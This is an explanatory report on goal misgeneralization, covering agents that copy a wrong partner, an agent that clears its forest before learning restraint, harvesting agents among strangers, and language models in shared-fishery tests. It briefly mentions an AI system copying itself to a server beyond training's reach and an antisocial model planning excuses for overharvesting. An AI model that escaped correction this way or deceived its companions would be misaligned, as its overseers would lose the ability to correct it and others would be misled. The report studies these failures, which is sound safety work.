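These single episodes show what the agent can do, but not how often it does it. They add to the test with 100 seeds because the agent stayed on the route in the second half of the last episode, when it had already collected penalties there and could no longer see a partner. It had therefore learned something closer to "repeat the route you were shown" than to "stay close to your partner". *Goal Misgeneralization* likewise describes the unintended goal as imitating the demonstration.

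A separate experiment tested whether the agent copies the expert's direction. Every game has two equally good solutions, one the reverse of the other, and the expert demonstrated one of them. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went in the expert's direction in every cycle it completed. Copying the direction does not hurt the agent's performance here, but it shows that the agent gets its route from the expert and does not just become more active when the expert is present.

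Bhoopchand and colleagues find the agent's response to a bad partner unsurprising, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. With a partner that is always right, "repeat what the partner does" earns the same reward as "repeat what the partner does unless it brings penalties", so training did not favour the more careful rule.

The penalties may even have encouraged the agent to keep following the anti-expert. An agent training with a reliable partner would still sometimes enter a wrong sphere, for example by taking a careless path or misremembering the order. The penalty then meant that the agent had strayed, and the best response was to return to the partner's route. If the agent learned this, it would attribute the penalties it received while following the anti-expert to its own mistakes. None of the experiments tests this explanation, but it would account for an agent that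 observes its penalties and follows anyway.

The researchers propose training the agent with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and some whose objectives differ from its own. They expect the agent to learn selective social learning, working out during an episode what to copy from whom and when to explore for itself.

### Learning whom to follow

Nobody appears to have repeated the anti-expert test on a GoalCycle3D agent that trained with varied partners. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), whose team included one of the GoalCycle3D researchers, comes closest. It returns to a gridworld, of 7 by 7 cells, where the agent has to find goals of three types in a hidden order. The agent gains 1 point for a right goal and loses 1 for a wrong one.

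Each episode had four trials of 30 steps. A partner that knew the sequence was visible throughout the first trial, for about two thirds of the second and one third of the third, and not at all in the last. The researchers wanted the agent to learn that other agents can be mistaken, so they corrupted some of the partner's knowledge, which sometimes made it walk purposefully to a wrong goal.

After training, agents learned from one another in a chain, with each generation watching the one before it. How well this worked depended on how accurate the training partner had been. In a simpler game, where the agent guesses the next digit of a hidden sequence, agents with very accurate training partners did worse in the chain. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the agents relying too much on their partners and getting too little practice at learning for themselves. Agents whose partners had been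 too random never learned to use other agents.

In the gridworld, the best training partners were more accurate than in the digit game, though still imperfect. The researchers suggest that learning from a partner is harder there because the agent must find the partner and keep up with it. Scores tended to drop slightly in the last trial or two, when the agents were mostly or entirely alone, so some over-reliance remained.

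This supports the proposal to vary the partners, since unreliable partners make an agent less dependent. But if they are too unreliable, the agent won't learn to follow anyone. The experiment also doesn't settle the hardest case, the anti-expert that is never right, because a noisy partner is right often enough to be worth following with some caution.

Other researchers build trust into the learner instead of hoping that it will emerge. Lee, Chirkov and colleagues, in *Trust Issues*, simulated a learner that searches an 11-by-11 grid for cells with high rewards while watching three others do the same. One of the others has similar tastes to the learner, one has unrelated tastes and one has roughly opposite tastes. For each of them, the learner keeps an estimate $\hat{\rho}$ of how well their tastes agree, from −1 to 1. It starts at 0 and updates the estimate after every choice:

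$$\hat{\rho}_{t+1} = \hat{\rho}_t + \alpha\,(\hat{r} - \hat{\rho}_t)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the agreement between predictions based on the learner's own experience and those based on the other agent's results, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, set to 0.05. If $\hat{\rho}$ is positive, the learner treats places where the other agent succeeded as promising. If $\hat{\rho}$ is close to zero, the learner ignores the other agent's successes, and if it is negative, the learner avoids those places.

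Over 50,000 simulated runs of 30 choices each, this learner performed nearly as well as one that knew the true agreements from the start. Its estimates also helped it in new grids with the same companions. A learner with the estimates reversed did badly, like the anti-expert's follower, because it trusted the wrong companion and did the opposite of what the right one indicated.

An agent that can invert advice can learn from a partner that is reliably wrong. Suppose an anti-expert in the five-sphere game completes the circuit 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. An agent that knew its partner was always wrong could rule out each sphere's two neighbours in that circuit, and the two remaining spheres would be the correct neighbours. One circuit would reveal the whole order, just as an expert's would.

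The learner in *Trust Issues* sees its companions' results as well as their choices, but the GoalCycle3D agent cannot see its partner's rewards. In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that also sees others' choices but not their rewards. It chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and judges the others mainly by how well their choices fit its own experience. The researchers proved that the learner's behaviour converges to the best option. In their experiments, it identified useful companions even when others acted randomly or poorly.

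A beginner has little experience to judge other agents by. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore have the learner also consider how consistent another agent's choices are. This helps against companions that act at random, but an anti-expert can be as consistent as an expert. To tell those two apart, the learner has to try something for itself or observe what happens when it follows.

A majority of reliable advisers can also help. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), several experts compare pairs of behaviours, and a program learns from their judgements both what to reward and how far to trust each expert. The program can assign negative trust to an expert who is systematically wrong and reverse that expert's judgements. The method assumes that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Without that assumption, reversing both the reward and the trust in every expert would fit the judgements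 equally well. The GoalCycle3D agent has only one partner, so it can't rely on a majority, but it observes its reward directly and doesn't have to infer it.

All of these methods require either that the learner has encountered partners not worth following or that its designers have planned for them, and neither was true of the GoalCycle3D agent.

### Deference as a safety proxy

A designer may well want an agent to defer to someone who knows the task better. Bhoopchand and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that adapts when a new chef arrives with different skills. Their agent is good at this kind of adaptation. It learned from recordings of a human player as well as from bots, although one team member made all the recordings and always demonstrated a correct route. However, the agent's behaviour with the anti-expert suggests that the robot would also pick up a chef's bad habits.

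The tests that show how well the agent defers do not reveal this problem. Take the CT score. If an anti-expert finishes with −20 points, and an agent copies it closely enough to finish with −20 as well, both while the anti-expert is there and after it has left, then

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{-20 - 20 - 2 \times 0}{2 \times (-20)} = \frac{-40}{-40} = 1,$$

which is the same score as for an agent that learns perfectly from an expert. The researchers meant the formula for use with experts only, so this is not an error on their part. But a designer who selected agents by this score would be selecting for faithful copying, whatever the quality of the original.

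Removing the bad partner does not solve the problem either, because the agent remembers the route. In tests with good partners, the agent kept doing well for several stretches of 900 steps after the partner had left, and it might follow a wrong route for as long. Someone who noticed the mistake would have to remove the partner and clear the agent's memory.

What deference is worth can be calculated from the partner's reliability. If the partner is right about a fraction $q$ of the spheres after the first, an agent that follows it everywhere earns an average of

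$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

points for each of them. In the gridworld, where a mistake costs 1.5, the average is $2.5q - 1.5$, so the partner has to be right more than 60% of the time for following to pay. In GoalCycle3D, a perfect follower earns 1 point per sphere behind an expert, breaks even behind a partner that is right half of the time, and loses 1 point per sphere behind an anti-expert.

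## Felling trees faster than they grow back

The shield and partner agents could not correct their mistakes because their training had ended. The agent in Tree Gridworld never stops training, but it still cuts down every tree in most of its forests before it learns to leave some standing.

The agent starts in a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees. Felling a tree earns 1 point and removes the tree. New trees appear in random empty cells whenever fewer than ten are standing. There are no episodes or resets, so an agent that has cleared the grid has to wait for trees to grow back.

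The agent sees the whole grid, so it can always see how many trees there are. It can learn the rule for regrowth only from experience. To train it efficiently, the researchers ran 256 copies of this world at once. A single policy controls the agent in every copy, and each copy fetches the latest version every 128 steps.

### How fast the trees grow back

When $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is less than ten, the probability that a new tree appears on a given step is

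$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right).$$

The main experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* uses $r_{\min} = 0.000001$, $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $n_{\max} = 10$. With five trees, the probability is $0.3 \times \log 6 / \log 11$, or about 0.22. With no trees, the logarithm is zero, so the probability is $r_{\min}$.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
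|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Thinning the forest from nine trees to five slows regrowth by only 22%, but felling the last tree makes regrowth almost 87,000 times slower. An agent that learns from experience therefore gets very little warning before the forest is nearly gone.

In the long run, the agent can't fell more trees than grow, so it can't average more than about 0.29 points per step. To reach that average, it would have to fell a tree the moment the forest reached ten, every time, because growth stops at ten. An agent that keeps about six trees standing can earn up to 0.24 points per step. Clearing a full forest brings in 10 points quickly, but the agent with six trees can earn as much in about 40 steps and still have its forest.

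### What felling the last tree costs

The last tree is worth 1 point, like any other. After felling it, the agent waits a million steps on average for the next one. In that time, an agent that kept six trees standing could have earned about 240,000 points.

Discounting later rewards doesn't make felling the last tree a good choice either. Suppose the agent leaves that tree alone and fells only the new ones that appear beside it. It then earns roughly 0.087 points per step, which is worth about

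$$\frac{0.087}{1-\gamma}$$

points in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 8.7 points, against 1 for felling the tree now. Felling it would be better only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.91, and designers usually choose a value closer to 1.

An agent that always heads for the nearest tree will destroy the forest. With nine trees on a 10 by 10 grid, it needs two or three steps on average to reach the nearest one, while a new tree takes 3.5 steps to appear. With one tree left, it needs six or seven steps, while a new tree takes 11.5. Felling therefore outpaces growth whether the forest is nearly full or nearly empty. The chance that a second tree appears before the agent reaches the last one is a little over 40%, so the agent will more often than not clear the grid.

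### Measuring how eagerly an agent fells

The number of trees left standing doesn't show how hard an agent is trying to fell them. The researchers therefore measured this separately with a score called affinity. To calculate it for a policy $\pi$ and a given number of trees $n$, they ran the policy for 200 steps on a grid with $n$ randomly placed trees. Every felled tree regrew immediately, so the number stayed the same throughout. They then compared the points earned with those of two reference policies:

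$$a_n^\pi = \frac{\rho_n^\pi - \rho_n^b}{\rho_n^g - \rho_n^b}$$

Here $\rho_n^\pi$ is the points the policy earned, $\rho_n^b$ is the average for an agent that moves at random, and $\rho_n^g$ is the average for a greedy agent that goes straight for the trees. An affinity of 0 matches random movement and 1 matches the greedy agent. For example, if the random agent averaged 10 points, the greedy agent averaged 50 and the policy earned 20, the affinity would be $(20-10)/(50-10) = 0.25$.

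The researchers repeated this test 100 times with each number of trees from one to ten, at various points in training. They caution that the trees in the test were probably easier to reach than those in the agent's own world. An agent fells nearby trees first, so the ones that remain tend to be far away.

A score near 0 can mean that an agent is holding back or that it doesn't know how to fell trees. Comparing its scores for different numbers of trees helps to tell these apart. An agent that can't fell trees will score near 0 however many there are, while one that is holding back will score near 0 when trees are scarce and much higher when there are plenty.

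### From a full forest to an empty one and back

*Goal Misgeneralization* marks four points in the agent's training:

| Point | Affinity | Trees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near 0, because the agent moves at random | Usually 10 | Low |
| B | Clearly above 0, even with 1 to 3 trees | Disappearing completely in most copies | Falling from its first peak to almost nothing |
| C | Near 0 with 1 to 3 trees | Recovering | Recovering |
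| D | Near 0 with 1 to 6 trees, much higher from 7 | Usually 6 to 9 | Restored |

At point A, the agent occasionally fells a tree by chance, and a replacement soon grows. The grid is usually full of trees, so nothing is growing, and any improvement in the agent's felling brings more reward.

This remains true until the first peak in reward. During this time, the rules "fell trees as fast as possible" and "fell trees fast while there are plenty" lead to almost the same actions, so training doesn't favour the second. By point B, the agent is skilled enough for the difference to matter, and it follows something close to the first rule. The copies offer little protection, because all 256 agents follow nearly the same policy and so make the same mistake at about the same time.

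Then almost all reward stops, and with it most of what the agent could learn from. In a single world, it would have to wait a million steps on average for one tree, and if it felled that tree straight away, it would probably have to wait as long again. With 256 empty worlds, a tree appears somewhere about every

$$\frac{1}{256 \times 0.000001} \approx 3{,}900$$

steps, or once in about 30 updates of the policy. That is still rare, but it gives the agent repeated chances to learn what happens when a lone tree survives for a while.

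Restraint probably develops from delays like this. If the agent fells the new tree at once, it earns 1 point and then nothing. If it happens to wander off instead, a second tree will appear after 11.5 steps on average, and if it fells none, there will be six trees after about 34 steps. Wandering therefore leads to more reward than felling, so training makes it more likely when trees are scarce. The agent's near-zero affinity at point C fits this explanation, because with one to three trees it fells about as many as an agent that moves at random.

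Even after the agent learns restraint, each cleared copy stays empty until its first tree appears, and about half of them will still be empty after 690,000 steps. The long period of low reward is therefore partly learning and partly waiting, and an agent that learned restraint as soon as it had cleared the trees would still have had to wait.

By point D, the agent fells freely when seven or more trees are standing and mostly leaves them alone when fewer are. This is close to the best it can do. With six trees, the forest grows only about 15% more slowly than with nine, and a few careless moves are unlikely to destroy it.

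The affinity test at this point also happens to show a behaviour continuing without its purpose. Restraint is useful because a thin forest grows slowly, but in the test every felled tree regrows immediately, so holding back protects nothing and lowers the score. The agent still held back when there were six trees or fewer, although it would have seen trees reappear whenever it felled one.

### Clumsiness mistaken for restraint

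At point A, the agent moved at random however many trees there were. It left ten trees alone just as it left two, although holding back served no purpose with ten standing. The forest stayed full only because the agent was bad at felling. The affinity scores therefore don't support the common description of the case, that the agent showed restraint in training and later lost it.

The agent wrongly carried over the habit of felling faster, which served a purpose while trees were plentiful but continued after they became scarce. The agent showed restraint only in response to the collapse. Unlike the behaviours that outlasted their purpose in the shield and partner cases, which looked protective or cooperative, this one was destructive, and only its early results looked harmless.

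The commenter in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* who saw the shield case as a lack of capability regarded the tree agent as a success. The commenter argued that a simple learner has to make a mistake once to learn from it, though a more sophisticated one might have had more foresight, and called failing only once "pretty impressive". The agent does end up doing what its designers wanted. An agent that had rarely seen a thin forest also may not have been able to fell sustainably at its first peak.

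The comment describes the trees as almost gone, but in most copies none were left. More importantly, the agent got a second chance only because its designers had included a one-in-a-million chance of regrowth.

### When the trees can't come back

The researchers also ran the experiment with $r_{\min}$ set to zero. The formula then gives zero for an empty grid, because $\log 1 = 0$, so a copy that loses its last tree stays empty forever. The agent again felled every tree and never recovered.

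This variant helps explain the recovery in the main experiment. Most copies there were completely deforested, but not all, so the agent might have learned restraint from the few forests that survived. In the variant, the forests also began in 256 separate copies, and some presumably lasted longer than others, but none survived. To learn restraint, the agent seems to need trees that grow back from nothing, although the researchers report this variant in only a few words and show no charts for it.

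An agent in the variant can fail permanently without being any greedier or less skilled. The two versions of the world are practically identical until the forest is first emptied, because the minimum regrowth rate has no effect while even one tree is standing. An agent therefore can't learn from experience which version it is in before it fells a last tree. If it can't rule out the version without regrowth, the only safe policy is never to clear the grid.

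More training would not help either, because an agent with no trees earns no points whatever it does, so no action looks better than another. The Goal Cycle agents that stopped after one tile had a similar problem, but they could still have earned a reward by moving to another tile.

### How much evidence there is

The team turned to Tree Gridworld after failing to get the shield case to work without resets. Once the shields were gone, the agent needed only a little tuning. Learning without resets had caused trouble before. In *Jelly Bean World* (2020), a simulated world for studying agents that never stop learning, several kinds of agent did well for about the first million steps, then got worse and eventually became stuck without any reward. A long stretch without reward is therefore not enough to show that an agent has pursued the wrong goal, because the learning algorithm may have failed.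 The tree agent's other measurements make such a failure unlikely. The trees disappeared as its felling improved, its affinity was above zero when few trees were left, and the reward returned once that affinity had dropped.

The published charts show a single run, which the researchers picked at random. They report the same phenomenon in runs with other random seeds, but don't say how many runs there were or how much the length of the collapse varied. The charts include 95% confidence intervals, but these can't reflect differences between seeds because they cover only one run. The video page for *Goal Misgeneralization* has recordings of the CoinRun, shield and partner agents but none of the tree agent.

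An attempt to repeat the experiment got only part of the way. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes a project for a course on AI alignment. Its author contacted the DeepMind researchers, who confirmed that they had not released any code or images for Tree Gridworld, and then rebuilt the world from the published description. The new version, called Treechop, is open source. It differs from the original in two ways that could affect the results:

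- The agent sees a picture of the game with drawn trees instead of simple layers of ones and zeros.
- It learns with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, whereas the DeepMind team used a different one called V-MPO.

The project produced a working game and an agent that had begun to learn. The agent trained for about 100,000 steps, roughly an hour on an ordinary processor. The author had not yet found a way to count the trees during training or to calculate affinity, and did not observe a collapse or a recovery. The project confirms that the description is detailed enough to build from, but it provides no evidence for or against the result.

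A longer run on the same equipment would not have settled much, because at 100,000 steps per hour and the published regrowth rate, a single empty forest would need ten hours on average to produce one tree. The author planned to rent the type of graphics processor that the DeepMind team had used, at a cost of about £45 for 30 hours, so the main obstacle to a replication seems to be the work of setting it up. Running it with different numbers of copies would also show how much the recovery depends on having 256 of them.

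### Restraint as a safety proxy

In Tree Gridworld, counting the remaining trees is a misleading way to judge whether an agent will preserve the forest. The random agent at point A, which is about to destroy the forest, looks slightly safer by this measure because it usually leaves all ten trees standing at that point, while the agent that has learned to fell sustainably usually leaves between six and nine.

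Measuring the reward as well would show that the first agent is merely unskilled, since it fells few trees even when there are plenty. But low reward alone doesn't show what the agent will do after it improves. At point A, the agent has no restraint to test for yet. The forest is safe because trees grow back faster than the agent fells them, and that margin shrinks as the agent becomes more skilled.

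A tester could have used the affinity test to detect the danger near the first peak in reward. By then, the agent's score with one to three trees was clearly above zero, which meant that it would keep felling trees in a thin forest. The test would not have harmed any real forest, because it runs on a separate grid where trees regrow immediately. However, it has to be repeated as the agent improves. At point A, the score would have been reassuringly close to zero, even though the agent was on its way to clearing the grid.

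Some judgements about the safety of current AI systems also rest on what the systems can't do. The AI company Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and accepted its conclusion because the model couldn't do such work in key areas. Inability is a good reason to consider a particular model safe, but it has to be checked again for each more capable successor.

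Continued learning can replace inability with real restraint, as it did at points C and D. How well this works depends on how quickly the damage heals. If $r_{\min}$ were a thousand times smaller, 256 empty forests would together produce only one tree every 3.9 million steps. The agent could still recover in principle, but its designers might stop training long before it did.

An agent may also damage the learning process itself. The DeepMind researchers give the example of an AI system that copies itself to another server, where training no longer changes it. Its developers could still correct the original, but the copy would keep the behaviour it had when it was made.

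## Whether learned restraint carries over to new companions

The tree agent learned not to harvest when trees were scarce, but it was the only agent in its forest. When several agents harvest the same resource, one may take what another spares. Restraint then benefits an agent only if the others also hold back or if it can keep them away. An agent that learned restraint with one set of companions might therefore keep holding back with new companions who take whatever it spares, much as the 25-step agents kept collecting shields.

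### A gridworld where apples need neighbours

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to collect apples in a gridworld. A collected apple regrows faster when more apples remain within two squares of its spot, and never regrows when none remain there. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a DeepMind test suite that includes a version of this game, called Commons Harvest, where apples regrow more slowly.

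| Apples within two squares | Average wait in the 2017 game | Average wait in Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never regrows | Never regrows |
| 1 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 10 steps | 40 steps |

Episodes last 1,000 steps, and then all the apples return. Because regrowth is local, agents can ruin one patch while the rest of the map stays healthy.

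A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may eat it first. Each agent gains by taking the apple, but the whole group loses the patch. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

### A recovery that needs no restraint

Perolat and colleagues first trained an agent alone on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat all the apples. The trained agent's reward rose steadily, and it learned to harvest the apples without exhausting them.

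They then trained groups on a larger map, with each agent learning separately from its own reward. These agents could also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. A hit doesn't change either agent's points directly, but an absent agent can't eat apples. Training passed through three phases:

1. **Naivety, until about episode 900.** The agents begin by moving at random and eating whatever they come across. They get better at finding dense patches and stop using the beam, which brings them no benefit yet. Apples stay plentiful.
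2. **Tragedy, until about episode 1,500.** The agents harvest so fast that the apples run out about halfway through an episode. At the worst point, they collect less than half as many as they did when moving at random.
3. **Maturity, from then on.** The agents discover that they can remove rivals when apples are scarce, and gradually start doing so when apples are plentiful too. The apples now last all episode, and the harvest slightly exceeds its original level.

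The first two phases resemble those of the lone tree agent, whose forest also stayed full only while the agent was clumsy. But the forest recovered because the agent learned to cut down fewer trees when they were scarce, whereas the apples recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. If a beam hit each agent after every 25 steps of play, each would be absent half the time, and twelve agents would deplete the apples no faster than six that were always present. In a similar experiment without the beam, the agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended.

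This collapse was also easier to recover from, because the apple agents started every episode with a full supply, while the tree agent had to wait for its forest to grow back.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a territory and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven exhausted most of the map. However, Perolat and colleagues did not report putting trained agents among unfamiliar companions, or taking the beam away from agents that had learned to use it.

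### What restraint can depend on

An agent might spare a shared resource for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart while its companions stay the same:

- **Punishment.** Taking too much brings a penalty or removal from play. An agent that responds to this threat should take more when the threat is gone.
- **Companions' restraint.** The agent holds back as long as the others do. It should take more among greedy companions.
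- **The state of the resource.** The agent holds back when little is left, whoever else is there. Its restraint should survive a change of companions, even if they eat what it spares.

Agents could have learned to hold back to avoid being removed by the beam, but this isn't needed to explain the recovery in the 2017 game, because removing harvesters reduces harvesting anyway. The agent with its own territory fits the last description better, because others couldn't easily take what it spared. It could therefore treat its part of the map almost as a lone agent would.

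### Trained agents among strangers

Melting Pot tests agents by changing their companions. The agents first train together. The researchers then mix them with bots they have never encountered and measure only the trained agents' average score. Neither the agents nor the bots learn during the test.

In the open version of Commons Harvest, sixteen agents share a map without defensible rooms. Leibo and colleagues trained them with A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, the last being the algorithm that also trained the tree agent. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents earned their own points, and a prosocial version, in which they shared points during training. The strangers harvest unsustainably and readily fire their beams.

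| Agents | Only familiar companions | 2 of 16 are strangers | 6 of 16 are strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, all three algorithms | 16.1 to 16.3 | 16.1 to 16.2 | 15.9 to 16.7 |
| Prosocial A3C | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random movement | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The selfish agents reproduce the tragedy of the commons, collecting about half as many apples as agents that move at random. The prosocial V-MPO agents together collect about 1,050 apples per episode, four times as many as the selfish agents, and they could hardly do this without leaving some apples unpicked.

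With two strangers present, the prosocial agents lose about two thirds of their points. Random agents, which have no learned restraint, also lose about two thirds, so most of the drop could come from the strangers eating the apples rather than from the prosocial agents losing their restraint.

The scores with six strangers are more informative. Selfish agents still collected about 16 apples each, and prosocial agents should have collected about as many if they had switched to grabbing apples as fast as possible. They collected between 5.5 and 13.4. This suggests that they kept sparing apples, which the strangers then ate, even though this restraint no longer served its purpose. The scores can't prove this, because the prosocial agents may also have been worse at racing for apples or spent more time out of play. However, Leibo and colleagues explain similar drops in other games in much the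 same way, saying that prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate and others could exploit them.

The team also filled all sixteen places with copies of a single trained agent. The prosocial A3C and V-MPO agents scored almost exactly as before, but the OPRE score fell from 64.0 to 43.7. Some OPRE agents had probably come to rely on others in the group behaving differently from them.

### Rooms that an agent can defend

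In the closed version of Commons Harvest, the apples grow in rooms with one entrance, which a single agent can defend. The selfish V-MPO agents score 99.4 among themselves, 96.8 with two strangers and 91.4 with six strangers. When four of them join twelve strangers, they still score 81.2.

Agents that harvested everything in their rooms would struggle to score this highly, because an exhausted patch never regrows. This is the clearest evidence in the 2021 tests that useful restraint carries over to new companions. The result is consistent with restraint that depends on the state of the resource, but the agents also need to keep others out. This version is less demanding than the open one because strangers who control a room harvest it sustainably, though not quite consistently.

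Sharing rewards in training didn't help agents carry restraint over to new companions. The prosocial V-MPO agents, which were trained this way, score 26.1 among themselves but only 4.7 when four of them join twelve unfamiliar agents.

A third version, called Partnership, gives each room two entrances, so two agents have to defend it together. Four prosocial V-MPO agents score 4.6 among twelve strangers that guard entrances and harvest sustainably, but 52.6 among twelve that harvest unsustainably. The sustainable harvesters are probably better at keeping visitors out of the rooms. A low score can therefore mean that an agent never reached the apples, in which case the score doesn't measure its restraint.

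### Restraint that outlives its penalty

The researchers' usual training methods had failed to reliably produce bots that would share a room. To create these well-behaved strangers, they penalized the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned to stay on their own side and harvest only there.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) note in *Melting Pot 2.0* that the bots never cross the line in the tests, even though the penalty for crossing it is absent. They made other bots peaceful in the same way, by penalizing them during training for firing their beams. Those bots never fire in the tests either, although firing is no longer penalized.

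Restraint learned from punishment can last after the punishment ends, even among new companions. The bots' policies are fixed and the penalties were never visible in the environment, so the bots can't detect that the rules have changed. It's unclear whether restraint would also last if the punishment came from other agents, whose presence or absence a bot could see. The researchers built the bots as test companions, not to measure persistence, so this conclusion relies on their description of the bots.

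The peaceful bots allow a better test of restraint than the 2021 strangers did. In the 2022 version of the open map, five trained agents share the apples with two strangers that harvest unsustainably. The strangers fire their beams in one scenario and never fire them in the other, which lets researchers study the effect of overharvesting without the threat of removal. Of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested, prosocial ones performed best on the open map and in Partnership, although selfish agents did better across the whole suite.

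*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a later training method that did better still, putting five copies of one agent on the open map with two exploiters. The copies averaged 1.63 on a scale where 0 and 1 are meant to mark roughly the worst and best expected performance, well above every other method in the comparison. The agent was the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do less well. The score also doesn't show how much of the success came from sparing apples and how much from driving the exploiters away.

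A public contest built on Melting Pot adds little on this question. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, none of the contest's four tasks was Commons Harvest, and the winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand.

### Language models sharing a fishery

Language models usually haven't been trained on the resource games researchers give them, so any restraint they show comes from elsewhere. GovSim, a widely used test, gives a group of models a shared resource such as a lake of fish. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, and each model privately chooses how much to take each month. What remains then doubles, up to 100 units. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

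A full lake can therefore supply 50 units a month indefinitely. If a group takes 70, the remaining 30 grow back to only 60, so the group cannot take 70 again the next month.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups in GovSim's original experiments failed to preserve the resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the test with models from 2024 or earlier. Groups that took more than 70% of the resource in the first month typically collapsed within one or two months. This happened to groups of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and several open models. Groups that took less than half at first, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, lasted all 12 months.

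Early restraint therefore lasted in these runs, though 12 decisions is a short time. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the runs do not test whether restraint carries over to new companions.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on several benchmarks inspired by biology and economics, including one about harvesting a renewable resource. Across the benchmarks, they found systematic failures that resemble runaway optimization, in which a system keeps maximizing something without limit. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that early restraint will last, but the overall finding doesn't establish whether it lasts in the harvesting task.

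*Social Priors* (2026) changed the companions by replacing one of five models in a sustainable fishery with a model trained to be antisocial. After that, no group reached the end of the 12 months. The antisocial model planned excuses before making its catch and used them when the others objected.

The collapse could have happened even if the other four kept their restraint. Suppose each of them takes 10 units from a full lake of 100 and the newcomer takes 30. The remaining 30 units double to 60, and the same catches the next month would empty the lake. To keep it at 60, the group could take no more than 30 in total. The newcomer's usual catch is already 30, so the other four would have to take nothing.

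The catch of a newcomer trained to be prosocial closely followed those of its companions. The newcomer might have been copying their restraint, or all five models might have been responding to the same conditions in the lake. Because the companions were restrained, this test doesn't show what the prosocial model would do among greedy ones.

Separating these explanations requires changing the lake as well as the companions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a fishery where this is possible. Its five models need 7 units each per round, or 35 in total, which a lake with a capacity of 100 can easily supply. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56. If the group kept taking 35 per round, starting from a full lake, the first catch would leave 21 units, which would double to 42. The second would leave 7, which would double to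 14, too few for a third catch. The group would have depleted the lake without ever taking more than was sustainable at the original capacity. To keep the smaller lake full, the models would have to cut their total catch to 28.

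## Why training does not separate a means from its purpose

Picking up a shield or walking behind a partner earns no points itself, but agents learn to do both because reward follows later. Training passes credit for that reward back to the earlier action without recording why the action helped. An agent can therefore keep choosing the action in situations where it brings no reward.

### How a later reward strengthens an earlier action

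In the simplest kind of trial-and-error learning, a single score covers a whole attempt. Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, build a simulated creature that learns to steer towards light. Its wiring consists of three numbers, which change a little at random before each attempt. If the attempt goes better than earlier ones, all three numbers shift in the direction of that change, including any whose change made no difference. The useless shifts take many attempts to cancel out.

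The algorithms that train gridworld agents give credit to individual actions. Suppose an agent without a shield has an apple on one side, a shield on the other and a monster approaching. In one episode it takes the apple for 1 point, then loses 3 points when the monster hits it three times, finishing with −2. In another it takes the shield, the monster runs into it and disappears, and the agent then collects the apple, finishing with 1. Going for the shield led to a score 1.5 points above the average of −0.5, and going for the apple led to one 1.5 points below it, so training makes the agent more likely to go for the shield and less likely to go for the apple.

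This calculation uses only the agent's actions and the points that followed, so it would give the same result if picking up the shield had earned the extra points directly.

Because later points are a noisy guide, many algorithms also train a second output of the network, the critic, to predict the return from what the agent currently observes. DeepMind's gridworld agents have one. In its simplest form, the credit for an action is then

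$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s)$ is the predicted return before the action, $V(s')$ is the predicted return after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the prediction is −0.5 before the agent takes the shield and 1 afterwards, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the credit is $0 + 0.99 + 0.5 = 1.49$. The agent gets this credit as soon as it picks up the shield, even though $r$ is zero.

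The critic, which predicts reward, can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of their CoinRun agent on 950 images from different stages of the game's levels. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin usually stood in training, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, and the policy had learned to move right, although the agent had been rewarded only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to predict reward correctly.

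### Behaviours that rise along with the reward

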